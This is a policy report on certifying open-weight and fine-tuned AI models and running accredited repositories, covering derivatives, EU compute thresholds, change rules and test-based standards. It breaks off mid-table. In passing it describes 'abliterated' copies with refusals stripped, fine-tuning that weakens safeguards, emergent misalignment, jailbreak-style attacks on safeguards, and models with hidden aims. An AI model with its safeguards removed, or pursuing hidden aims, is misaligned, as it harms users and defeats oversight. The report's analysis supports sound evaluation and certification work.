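# Certifying fine-tuned and open-weight AI models and running accredited model repositories

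## Open-weight models, fine-tuning and what a certificate is

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model that anyone can download, run and alter on their own computer. A certificate is a third party's written statement that a named thing meets a named standard. Shoppers, insurers and governments rely on certificates for electrical goods, organic food and aircraft parts, but open-weight models have no settled counterpart. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) surveyed the rules in Europe, the United States, China and Britain and found no commonly adopted standard even for the earlier question of when a developer should publish an advanced model's weights.

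### Weights and openness

A language model turns text into numbers, performs a long series of multiplications and additions on them, and produces a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them, over a very large amount of text, until the predictions improve. Nobody writes the weights by hand, and nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading them the way a programmer reads source code. A model with 27 billion weights is a file of 27 billion numbers plus a short program for using them.

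The developer of a closed model keeps the model's weights on its own servers. Customers send requests to the developer, which can filter them, log them or cut off a customer's access. Once a developer publishes the weights, that control passes to whoever has a copy.

An "open-weight" model is not necessarily "open-source", though company announcements often blur the two. The Open Source Initiative, in *ATO 2026* (2026), ties open-source AI to the freedoms to use, study, modify and share a system. Studying a model properly takes more than its weights, and the Initiative's definition also asks for an account of the training data. When Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none came with that account. Mozilla points to a Swiss public consortium as an exception, since it released its model's weights, data and training code together. With the weights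 alone, a certifier can test what a model does but has to take the developer's word for a statement such as "we trained on no private medical records".

### One model and its copies

In August 2026, for example, the Chinese company Alibaba published Qwen3.8-27B, a model with roughly 27 billion weights. Alibaba chose the data, ran the training, wrote the model card (the document that describes a model's making, uses and limits), picked a licence and uploaded the files to Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. Alibaba controlled everything until the upload. Hugging Face now controls the model's page and can label it or take it down, but cannot control copies people have already downloaded. By late October 2026, Hugging Face's *Models* page showed 7.52 million downloads of the model.

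Suppose an insurance company downloads the file and wants it to draft letters in the house style. It fine-tunes the model, which means that it continues the training on a few thousand of its own letters, and the weights shift. The insurer controls the new data and the result. Alibaba has no part in it and may never hear of it. (Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards when nobody intends that, as Özcan and colleagues note.)

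If the insurer has published its version, a hobbyist can then merge it with another derivative of Qwen that is good at programming. In the simplest kind of merge, each new weight is an average of the corresponding weights in the two models, equal to (1 − t) times the first plus t times the second, for some t between 0 and 1. This takes no training data and little computing power. It works only because both models descend from the same base model, so their weights line up. The hobbyist chooses the two models and t, then finds out how the merged model behaves by trying it.

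Someone else compresses the merged model. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, so 27 billion weights take up about 54 gigabytes. Rounding each weight to 4 bits reduces that to about 14 gigabytes, which fits on a good home graphics card. The rounding changes almost every weight slightly. The model usually behaves much as before, but a tester has to check that it does.

Copies often combine several of these steps. One derivative of Qwen3.8-27B, with 1.73 million downloads, has a name that includes "Fusion", "Heretic", "Uncensored", "CODER" and "GGUF", a file format popular for compressed models. The name is the uploader's own description, and downloaders have little other information about what was changed.

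Modified copies of a model can also be downloaded more often than the original. In late October the Hugging Face page for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, showed 117,000 downloads. A compressed version by a laboratory at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria showed 1.38 million, nearly twelve times as many. Another copy, with 27,000 downloads, was labelled "abliterated", hobbyists' slang for a model altered to remove its tendency to refuse requests. Download counts don't measure how many people use a model, and many people reach DeepSeek's model through online services instead. Still, a certificate for DeepSeek's own file would have covered fewer than one in ten of these downloads.

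The developer's remaining control is the licence, which often restricts little. More than 80% of Chinese models with over 20 billion weights carry permissive licences that allow others to modify them and build businesses on them, according to Hugging Face figures in 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起*, a Chinese news item of August 2026. Stricter terms are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues recount that Meta forbade military use of its open-weight models, but people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes anyway.

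### The chain of trust

An electric kettle can illustrate the differences between four activities that people often confuse. A manufacturer that wants to sell a kettle in the European Union tests it, signs a declaration that it meets the safety rules and puts the CE mark on the base. This is self-declaration, because no outsider has to examine the kettle. A consumer magazine that buys the kettle, boils it several hundred times and prints the results has carried out an evaluation. The magazine may be independent and thorough, but it attests only to what it measured.

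A manufacturer that wants a kettle certified goes to a certifier, such as BSI in Britain. A laboratory tests the kettle against a published standard, which sets limits on things like leaking current and surface temperature. The certifier reviews the results and, if they pass, issues a certificate that names the kettle and the standard. The national accreditation body, UKAS in Britain, accredits the certifier and the laboratory after checking that they are competent and impartial. It does not assess the kettle itself, so a kettle can be certified but not accredited. In this report, an accredited repository is a public collection that lists or hosts only models certified by recognised certifiers and shows the current status of each certificate.

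| Link | For a kettle | For an open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Limits on current, heat and so on | Limits on what the model does, in stated tests |
| Tester | Electrical laboratory | Evaluation laboratory, public or private |
| Certifier | Reviews the tests and issues the certificate | The same, for an exactly identified file |
| Accreditation body | Checks the laboratory and the certifier | The same, with staff who understand AI testing |
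| Public register | Lists valid certificates | Lists valid certificates and the files they cover |

A buyer who trusts the certificate relies on every row. If the standard is vague, even an honestly issued certificate can be worthless. Without the register, a buyer cannot tell a valid certificate from a withdrawn or forged one.

Parts of this chain already exist for AI. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It concluded that the model probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release and roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026. Z.ai had reported no cyber benchmark results, so buyers had no self-declaration of cyber capabilities to compare with CAISI's findings. CAISI's assessment is a useful evaluation by a competent public body,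 but it is not a certificate, because CAISI set no pass mark and did not commit to vouching for the file afterwards.

Certifying a model is easier than certifying a kettle in one way and harder in another. A kettle certifier has to inspect the factory because later kettles may be worse than the sample, whereas a model file can be copied exactly. But people can also modify a model and distribute it to a million others under a similar name, which rarely happens with kettles.

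### The size of the ecosystem

Hugging Face listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026. The total had grown from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of the year, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 that summarised a report by Hugging Face. That is about 2,500 new models a day, far more than any group of human certifiers could examine.

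Most of them are hardly used. In the same figures, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 downloads ever, and 1.5% of the repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. That 1.5% is about 44,000 repositories, which is still a lot, but a scheme that relies heavily on automated tests could conceivably handle them. However, popularity is a poor guide to danger. Among models of known size, those with fewer than one billion weights account for 83% of all downloads to date, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%. A scheme that chose models by downloads would spend its effort on small models and miss most of the capable ones.

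Three Chinese companies, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and DeepSeek, hold most places among Hugging Face's favourite models, the news site 凤凰网 reported in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). Developers have built more than 170,000 derivatives on Qwen alone. Chinese models made up 41% of Hugging Face downloads in August (Stan, *Hugging Face CEO*, 2026). 华尔街见闻 reported that most US open models above 100 billion weights released from January to July were fine-tuned, compressed or converted versions of Chinese ones. A US certifier may therefore need facts about a model's origins that only a Chinese company has.

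### How far open models trail closed ones

The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed models, though the exact gap depends on the measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a general capability index and finds the date when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

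*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, reports a longer gap. The top open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch's index of cybersecurity skill. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) compares that score with those of two closed OpenAI models: GPT-5.4, with 157 in March, and GPT-5.5, with 162 in April.

Part of the difference comes from what is being measured. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an average lag of four months in general capability since January 2026, much shorter than Epoch's figure for cyber. Timing also explains part of it, because Epoch published the cyber comparison on 16 October and Moonshot did not release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model Raschka puts in the lead, until 4 November. Neither source shows how much that model would narrow the cyber gap. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading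 Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, put two earlier open models four to seven months behind on cyber, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Open models may do better on questions their developers could see in advance, so all the public figures may somewhat understate the lag. Raschka also counts only closed models on public sale, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

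The lag in Raschka's numbers has not shrunk steadily towards zero. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at launch in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64. A model that trails the frontier can still be very capable. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. A certification scheme has a few months, perhaps half a year, between when a dangerous ability is first seen in a closed model and when it appears in a model file that anyone can copy.

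### What openness gives, and why anyone would want a certificate

Openness has real benefits, and a certification scheme that suppressed them would not be worthwhile. Outside researchers can inspect and alter an open-weight model and repeat one another's experiments, which a closed service largely prevents. People can also run the model on their own hardware, so a hospital or law firm can keep its records on site. Mozilla describes East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease with a model on a phone that has no signal, and a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market.

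Lower price is the benefit of open-weight models with the clearest numbers, at least for work they can do. 凤凰网 gives list prices of $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2 and $50 for Claude Fable 5, and GLM-5.2 scored higher on a test of web-page design. But Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch's staff gave six models tasks from their own work, the open-weight ones struggled even with the well-defined tasks. There is little evidence about open-weight models' effects on the wider economy, so Özcan and colleagues had to infer them from studies of open science and open-source software.

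Openness also weakens a few companies' control over who may use AI and for what. The effect is smaller at the top of the supply chain, where a handful of firms make the base models and one repository, Hugging Face, distributes most of them. Hugging Face may also be getting a new owner. Nvidia was buying it for $12.9 billion, according to 钛媒体's *英伟达129亿美元买下Hugging Face，开源社区终究逃不过委身巨头的宿命？* in August 2026, and Nvidia is one of the two companies that published the most new models there this year.

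The case for certificates starts with the buyer. A town council or small clinic choosing among three million files has only a name, a download count and a model card written by the uploader. It cannot run serious safety tests, and it would be wasteful for every council to try. Governments also buy models and want a way to tell careful releases from careless ones. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes an equivalent model with minimal evaluation, and that outsiders cannot verify what either did. This also hurts careful developers, who pay for testing but can show customers nothing that a rival could not also write in a model card. Firms that only fine-tune have another reason to want certificates, because their customers will ask about a base model the firm did not make.

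Whether certificates can meet these wants depends on three questions. Can a certificate for an open-weight model be true when a certifier issues it, given what tests can find? Can it stay true when anyone may change the model and new attack methods keep appearing? Does it still matter if uncertified copies of the same model circulate freely?

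## Deciding what the certificate covers and which changes end it

Before testing anything, a certifier has to decide what the certificate covers. "This model is safe" could be a claim about a file, a chatbot built around the file, everything a company publishes under one name, or the way the company works. The choice determines what a buyer learns from the certificate and which later changes end it.

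### Four things a certificate can name

The narrowest certificate covers one exact weight file. The buyer learns that this file passed certain tests under the conditions the laboratory used. Any change to the file can be detected from its hash (a short code computed from the contents). But the certificate doesn't show changes to anything around the file. The same weights behave differently with a new system prompt (the standing instructions that come before each conversation), without a content filter, or with access to a company's email. The certificate also doesn't cover compressed copies.

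The exact-file rule is slightly too strict if taken literally, because converting a file to another format changes its hash without changing any weights. A study for the European Commission's research centre, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), lists changes that cannot affect behaviour, such as a new storage format, different chips, and faster algorithms that give identical results. A sensible certificate therefore covers the weights, and allows a conversion once an automated check confirms that they still match.

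A certifier can instead assess a model together with its surrounding software and intended use, for example a hospital's tool for drafting discharge letters. This assessment is closest to what the hospital wants to know, but it is much less informative for a second hospital with different prompts and records.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives examples of how an assessment of this kind can become out of date. A retailer buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs, and its personnel department later uses it to choose existing staff for promotion, or lowers the shortlist cut-off in the settings without changing the software. In the hospital example, a system scores patients' surgical risk and passes the scores to other vendors' systems, including a ward alarm that uses them to set its thresholds. The vendor retrains the scoring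 system on data from more recent patients, as an approved plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for the elderly. The alarm may then miss deteriorating patients, even though nobody has changed it and its own documentation is in order.

A certificate for a model family, such as "Qwen3.8", means that the certifier tested some members and judged the others to be similar. But the developer can later add a larger or differently trained model under the same name, so family certification works better if the certifier defines the family by a rule, such as "this base file and the 8-bit compressions that this program makes from it". The certificate cannot cover derivatives that outsiders build, because nobody vouches for what they did.

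Finally, the certifier can audit the process by which the developer selects data, tests models, keeps records and handles complaints. The buyer learns that the developer has a method and appears to follow it, but not that any particular model passed a test. The certificate stays the same even if every model the developer makes changes. Unlike a test of a model file, a process audit also covers models that don't exist yet.

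For open-weight models, it is best to start by certifying the exact file, because anyone who downloads the model can check that their copy matches. A system certificate can then refer to the certified file, and a developer that does well in a process audit can qualify for quicker retests. Certificates for exact files lapse often, however, so the scheme needs clear rules about changes.

### The European Union's one-third rule

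EU law has had to answer the related question of whether someone who downloads a model and fine-tunes it counts as a "provider". The 2024 AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, meaning those that can do a wide range of tasks, to document the model and publish a summary of its training data, among other duties. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must also assess and reduce large-scale dangers.

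Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a model becomes the provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The suggested sign of such a change is that the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it).

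A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are the weights, and tokens are the pieces of words in the training text. For each token, each weight takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it. For a base model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives

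6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

One third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning the model on 100 million tokens, several hundred novels' worth of text, takes

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations,

which is about one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. The 6 and the 8 billion appear in both calculations and cancel out, so a fine-tuner would need a third of the original amount of text, 5 trillion tokens, to become a provider. The Commission chose a relative threshold so that it would treat small and large models equally.

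A modifier who can neither find out nor estimate the original model's compute uses a fallback threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations if that model carries systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ otherwise. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the fallback is about seven times lower than the true threshold. The fine-tune's compute is still about 7,000 times lower than the fallback.

Modifiers therefore become providers only "in exceptional circumstances", as the European Commission's *General FAQ* puts it, and even then they must document only their own changes and new data. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the guidelines describe how the Commission will enforce the Act, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

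The European Commission has said it may change the rule as technology develops. In August 2026 its download page still offered the 2025 text of the guidelines. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm bulletin, dates the guidelines to 2026, but it gives two different days and describes no new threshold, so the date looks like a mistake rather than evidence of a revision.

### Why compute is a poor sign of a change in safety

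The rule is a very poor test of whether a safety certificate still holds. The Commission itself calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold. The rule is more useful for deciding who has to do paperwork, because it is easy to apply and fairly hard to dispute.

A small amount of computing can change a model a great deal. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg point out that even minimal fine-tuning can cause "emergent misalignment", in which training on something narrow makes a model misbehave in unexpected ways. They imagine an organisation that fine-tunes a capable model on hate speech. If the organisation isn't a provider, nobody has to assess the result, since the original developer had no part in it.

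The mismatch is even larger for merging. Averaging two 8-billion-parameter models takes about three operations per weight, or 2.4 × 10¹⁰ in total. Counting only the merging, that is ten trillion times less than the threshold. Changing a prompt or removing a filter requires no training.

How much a given amount of compute changes a model also depends on the method and the aim. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that adding skills or knowledge to a model is much harder than removing them. A safeguard is often a learned habit of refusing certain requests, so removing one presumably takes relatively little compute. Conversely, a company could use a third of the original compute to teach a model better Danish without changing its safety much.

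The Commission's rule for what counts as the same model doesn't help a certifier either. It treats everything the original provider does after the start of the main training run, including compression and merging, as further development of the same model. That makes sense for a law that imposes continuing duties, but if a certificate used the same rule, the developer could fine-tune the model into something quite different and stay certified.

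Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third threshold but add "consequence scanning", a structured look at what could go wrong, borrowed from engineering. A modifier who met either test would become a provider. For example, letting a model look things up in an ordinary company archive would usually raise no concern, but connecting it to a nuclear regulator's files would. Consequence scanning takes little effort and would catch the obvious cases. It would probably miss emergent misalignment, however, because someone reviewing training data that seems harmless will expect harmless results.

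They also consider treating every fine-tune as substantial until tests show otherwise, but reject this as too heavy a burden on small firms. That objection is strong against a law that binds everybody, but weaker against a voluntary certificate, because the applicant has asked for the tests.

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose measuring the change in behaviour directly. In one version, a laboratory scores the original and the altered model on several capabilities and adds up the absolute differences. If the original scores 70, 60, 80 and 50, and the altered model scores 70, 58, 80 and 41, the distance is 0 + 2 + 0 + 9 = 11. They prefer this sum to the largest single difference, here 9, because when successive changes move the scores in the same direction, their distances add up to the total distance. For a safety certificate the largest difference may matter more, since a model fails if it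 breaks even one limit.

A laboratory can also compare the two models answer by answer. The study suggests a measure called CAPA, equal to (A − E) / (1 − E), where A is how often the two models agree and E is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree by chance. CAPA equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It could reveal when a compressed model keeps its overall score but gets different questions right.

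However, a model can keep all its capabilities while its propensities (what it tends to do with them) change. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to future work. Removing a model's refusals is one such change, so a certifier would have to compare results on safety tests as well as capability scores. The researchers also set no threshold for how much change is too much, which they regard as a matter of policy.

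### How other fields treat a changed product

FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data. An accredited laboratory tests a module, and a joint US and Canadian programme issues a certificate for a specific version in specific operating environments. If the vendor changes the module, the certificate does not automatically cover the new version. Changes that don't affect security need little more than paperwork. Limited security changes require retesting of what changed, plus regression tests to check that everything else still works. Changes that affect 30% or more of the security-relevant features require a full new validation.

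OpenSSL, a free encryption library that much of the internet relies on, shows how validation can cover only part of a program that anyone can edit. Since version 3.0, the project has kept its approved algorithms in a small separate component and obtained validation for specific versions of it. Users can update the rest of the library and keep the validated component. Anyone may also edit that component and build their own version, but that version is not validated.

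The arrangement has drawbacks. In 2013 the OpenSSL project found that one random-number generator in its validated module did not work at all, even though the module had passed its tests. The project decided to remove the generator rather than repair it, partly because changing validated code was slow and expensive. The following year, the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL let attackers read the memory of many web servers. The flaw was outside the validated module, so the certificate remained accurate even though the servers were vulnerable.

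Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smart cards, relies more on judgement. After a change, the developer writes an analysis of its impact. If the certification body agrees that the effect on security is minor, it extends the certificate to the new version. If the effect is major, a laboratory evaluates the product again and reuses earlier evidence where it can. The scheme also provides for reassessing an unchanged product, because attackers may have found new methods since the original evaluation.

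The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI medical devices include a predetermined change control plan in their original application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test each one, and the risks. For example, a company might plan to retrain an X-ray classifier on images from more brands of scanner, and to release the new version only if it misses no more tumours than the old one on a fixed set of images. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. The AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. CERRE explains that changes the provider planned for in the initial assessment don't trigger another.

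Several of these practices also apply to model weights. A certifier can name an exact version and the test conditions, and treat edited copies as uncertified, as with OpenSSL. It can also reassess a model that hasn't changed, since people keep finding new ways to make old models misbehave.

Developers can edit the rest of OpenSSL without changing the approved algorithms in its validated component. A model has no separate component for its safeguards, so a fine-tuner cannot be sure of leaving them unchanged. CERRE notes that under the EU's general guide to product rules, manufacturers need not repeat tests on aspects that a change did not affect. But nobody can reliably tell in advance which aspects of a model will be unaffected by a change to its weights. A partial retest can therefore reuse paperwork, but it has to repeat the safety tests.

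A change control plan for weights has to commit the developer to testing the model after each change, rather than to a forecast of what the change will do. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can put a limit on how far a given amount of fine-tuning will shift a model's behaviour, and they doubt that one will appear soon. The plan also binds only the company that agreed to it, not a hobbyist who downloads the weights.

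### Which changes end the certificate

CERRE recommends that regulators publish lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial, like those already in European guidance on medical software. The table applies the reasoning above to model weights. In a partial retest, the certifier repeats the safety tests but reuses its earlier review of documents and data. For a new certificate, it repeats the whole process.

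| Change | Certificate for a weight file | Certificate for a system | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New prompt | Stands | Partial retest | The weights stay the same, but instructions can bring out new behaviour |
| Compression | Partial retest | Partial retest | Rounding changes almost every weight but adds no new training data |
| Small adapter | New certificate, or partial retest under an agreed plan | Same as for the file | A little training can change behaviour widely |
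| Full fine-tune | New certificate | New certificate | New data can affect anything the model does |
| Merge | New certificate | New certificate | Two models that pass separately may fail when combined |
| Added tools | Stands | New certificate | A model that can send email or run code can do new kinds of harm |

Small adapters are the hardest case. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that someone trains without changing the base model. In the most popular method, low-rank adaptation, the extra weights form two thin grids of numbers, whose product is added to a large grid in the base model. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 contains about 16.8 million weights. The two thin grids, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096, contain 65,536 in total, or 0.4% as many, yet their product can change all 16.8 million. The base file keeps its certificate, but people run the base model and adapter together.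 A partial retest is reasonable when there is an agreed plan and the certificate holder trains the adapter on a kind of data that the certifier has already reviewed.

The table may look stricter on prompts than Hacker and Holweg, but they address a different question, which is who becomes the provider of a model. They regard a new system prompt as normally insubstantial unless it introduces a major risk, for instance by telling the model to produce hate speech. CERRE, writing about whole systems, includes prompts that unlock new capabilities among the changes that may alter risk. Companies reword their prompts constantly, so the retest for a new prompt would have to be automatic and cheap, and a plan could exempt spelling corrections.

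Because compressed copies are so popular, a developer would do well to submit the common versions along with the original. The certifier could then test them all at once, and most users would have a certified file from the start.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose a rule allows each update to lower a safety score by at most 3 points. Five updates that each lower it by 2 points would all pass, and the model would end up 10 points worse. CERRE suggests checking periodically whether a series of minor updates has become a substantial one, though it warns about the extra burden. Comparing each version with the one the certifier originally tested, rather than the previous one, would solve much of the problem.

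### When legal liability and regulatory status differ

A company's duties under the AI Act can change while the model file's certificate remains valid. If a firm starts using a general chatbot to rank job applicants, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, although the model's weights have not changed. According to Mayer Brown, the duties for such uses were recently postponed and now apply from 2 December 2027. Hacker and Holweg think screening even a few candidates is enough to make a firm such a provider, including when a person checks the result. CERRE finds the law less clear when HR staff only ask the chatbot to summarise CVs.

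The Commission's guidelines on the one-third rule apply only to the AI Act and expressly leave aside liability, meaning who has to pay when someone is harmed. A fine-tuner who uses one fifty-thousandth of the threshold has few duties under the Act but can still be sued.

Hacker and Holweg argue that whoever substantially modifies a model counts as its manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive and may be liable for its defects. The directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Hacker and Holweg want courts to apply the same test under the directive and the AI Act, so that a modifier would become either both a provider and a manufacturer or neither. This would be simpler, but it is a proposal, and courts may set different thresholds under the two laws.

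Ordinary negligence law can also apply when nobody has modified the model. Hacker and Holweg describe a factory that connects a model to maintenance records, some of them outdated, and a worker who is injured after following the model's advice. In their view, the factory is not a model provider but would clearly be liable. Standard tests might well have missed the problem, because the model's answers matched the records it had. A certificate for the weight file would have been accurate but would not have helped the worker.

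Hacker and Holweg think the original developer should generally not be liable for risks that come only from how a customer uses a model, unless, for example, the developer failed to warn of known limitations. They suggest keeping an untouched copy of the base model. After an accident, investigators could then give the same request to the base model and the customer's version to see whether the fault was there before the customer's changes. Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model, and a certificate for the exact file would identify which copy to use.

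## Choosing standards that tests can support

A standard is only useful if a certifier can tell whether a model meets it. People want certificates to cover at least seven claims: that the developer trained on lawful data, that the model is as open as advertised, that the developer is well run, that bias is limited, that the model refuses harmful requests, that it lacks some dangerous ability, and that it has no hidden aims. A certifier can settle some of these claims with documents and others with tests, but nobody yet has a method for settling whether a model has hidden aims.

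### Lawful data

The non-profit Fairly Trained certifies generative AI by the source of its training data. Its *Licensed Model Certification* requires every item of training data to be in the public domain, belong to the developer, carry a suitable open licence, or come from a supplier under a contract for training. The developer must also check its suppliers' rights and keep records for each training run. Applicants answer questions in writing, and Fairly Trained reviews the answers and repeats the review every year. Even the largest company pays only $500 to apply and $6,000 a year, which might cover a careful reading of documents but not a search through trillions of words.

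Fairly Trained launched the certificate in January 2024 with nine firms. In December 2025 its list, *Certified models*, had 13 entries, 12 in music or sound and only one, KL3M, in language models. Since August 2024, a company has been able to put a badge on a single certified model inside a larger product if it tells users which parts are not certified. Fairly Trained's *Updating our individual model certification* names two companies that did so, Jen and Kits AI.

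For fine-tuned models, the most important rule is that any third-party or open model the applicant builds on must meet the same requirements. The same applies to any model that generated synthetic training data. An insurer that fine-tunes Qwen on its own letters owns all the new data, but it could not get the certificate unless Qwen's original training data also qualified.

Fairly Trained does not certify models whose developers rely on fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. Its certificate therefore covers licensing, which is a stricter test than legality in some countries. Courts have also ruled differently on legality. *AI, Copyright, and the Commons* (Hollich, 2026) lists a US ruling that Anthropic's training was fair use and an Indian ruling in OpenAI's favour. But *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that on 29 September 2026 a US appeals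 court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used 2,243 summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a competing product.

Two of the European rulings on Hollich's list matter especially for open weights. A British court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion is not an infringing copy, because the model does not store the pictures it learned from, but a German court held that OpenAI infringed copyright by storing song lyrics in its model. If weights can contain copies, a repository that hosts the weights may be distributing those copies, at least in Germany.

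A certifier cannot realistically check every work in the training data either. The US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of protected works, as Techdirt pointed out in a June 2026 article opposing a California bill that would require developers to identify such works. California already requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, but these are high-level descriptions and need not list individual works (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). A certifier could truthfully state that the developer produced licences for the sources it listed. A claim that the model was "lawfully trained" would need to specify a country and probably a date.

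### Openness and good management

Openness is the easiest of the seven claims to check, since a certifier can download the files and read the licences. *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (LF AI & Data, 2024) sorts models into three classes. For Class III, the lowest, a developer must publish the model's architecture, final weights, a technical report, test results, a model card and a data card (a summary of the training data). Class II adds the code for training, running and testing the model, along with the test data. Class I adds the training data, the code that prepared it, a research paper and weights from intermediate stages of training.

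According to Le Hors (2024), one motive for the framework was that some developers call their models open source while using restrictive licences. Under the framework, an open licence must allow use for any purpose, so a developer whose licence forbids military use, as Meta's did, cannot reach even Class III. A single certificate therefore cannot require both full openness and a binding acceptable use policy.

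A model can also meet the framework's openness requirements without its data being lawful. A Class I developer must publish its datasets but may do so under any licence, "including unlicensed". Outsiders can then look for infringing material, but publication doesn't show that there is none. The developer must also report safety test results, but no class requires a minimum score, so a model with very poor results can still qualify.

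Nobody independent has to confirm a class, so it is not a certificate in this report's sense. LF AI & Data describes its scoring tool as giving a "self-service score". An independent check would often be quick and would catch gross exaggeration. The European Open Source AI Index looked at Lumo, an assistant that the Swiss company Proton called open source, and found that nothing about it was open. Confirming that a published dataset is complete is harder and may require retraining the model.

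The Open Source Initiative's definition gives a yes or no instead of a class. It came out in October 2024, six months after the framework, according to *MOT*, an article about the scoring tool. Meta thought the definition too narrow, while some free-software advocates objected that it asks only for a detailed description of the training data, not the data itself, so others cannot rebuild the model. *AI Openness*, published in July 2026 by the British open-technology group OpenUK, concludes that the definition "did not gain support" and that scoring each component separately is probably better.

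A list of components seems right for a certificate because it serves both a buyer who needs to inspect the data and one who only needs permission to modify the weights. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology* takes this approach, and notes that the base model's licence or secrecy may limit a derivative's score. None of the models that Artificial Analysis (2025) assessed at the index's launch got full marks.

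ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for good management of AI. To be certified, a company sets an AI policy, assesses risks and effects on people, assigns responsibilities, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. An outside auditor reads the records and interviews staff. Certificates normally last three years, with a check each year. Amazon Web Services announced its certificate in November 2024, and Anthropic announced its own in January 2025.

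The certificate attests that an organisation runs such a system for a stated range of activities. The standard sets no limits on what a model may do, so a company could follow its procedures, accept a risk that others would refuse, and keep its certificate. The standard also suits the hobbyists who make many derivatives poorly, because they have no management to audit.

### Bias, refusals and dangerous abilities

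Tests can support claims about behaviour that specify the behaviour and the conditions. Singapore's AI Verify combines software tests with a questionnaire about governance. The organisation that deploys a system runs the tests, which cover properties such as bias between groups and robustness to specified inputs. Outsiders can review and repeat the tests. The output is a report of measured results, with little claimed beyond them.

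AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests whether a chatbot gives harmful answers. A program sends the chatbot a set of prompts, and other AI models judge which answers break the rules. The chatbot gets one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* explains that a good grade means that a chatbot is low risk compared with accessible models of the day, "not that it is risk free". A chatbot could therefore drop a grade without changing, because other models had improved. A certificate based on such a grade has to give the version and date of the comparison.

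On the page for its French test, MLCommons warns that test results can differ considerably from actual behaviour. Real users did not write the prompts, and the automatic judges make errors. Attacks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, matter more than these limitations. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" in normal use, but every model did worse under attack. The version of the test with such attacks was still a draft, numbered 0.5, in June 2026. A certificate for refusals should report results with and without attacks.

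Standards for dangerous abilities are harder to set, because tests can easily show that a model has an ability but can only suggest that it lacks one. If experts get a model to write a working attack on a bank's software, they have shown that it can, but if they fail, others with more time might succeed. An honest certificate would therefore state who tested the model, what tools and budget they had, and that they did not get it to write such an attack.

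| Claim | Evidence needed | Can a certifier get it? | Nearest existing scheme |
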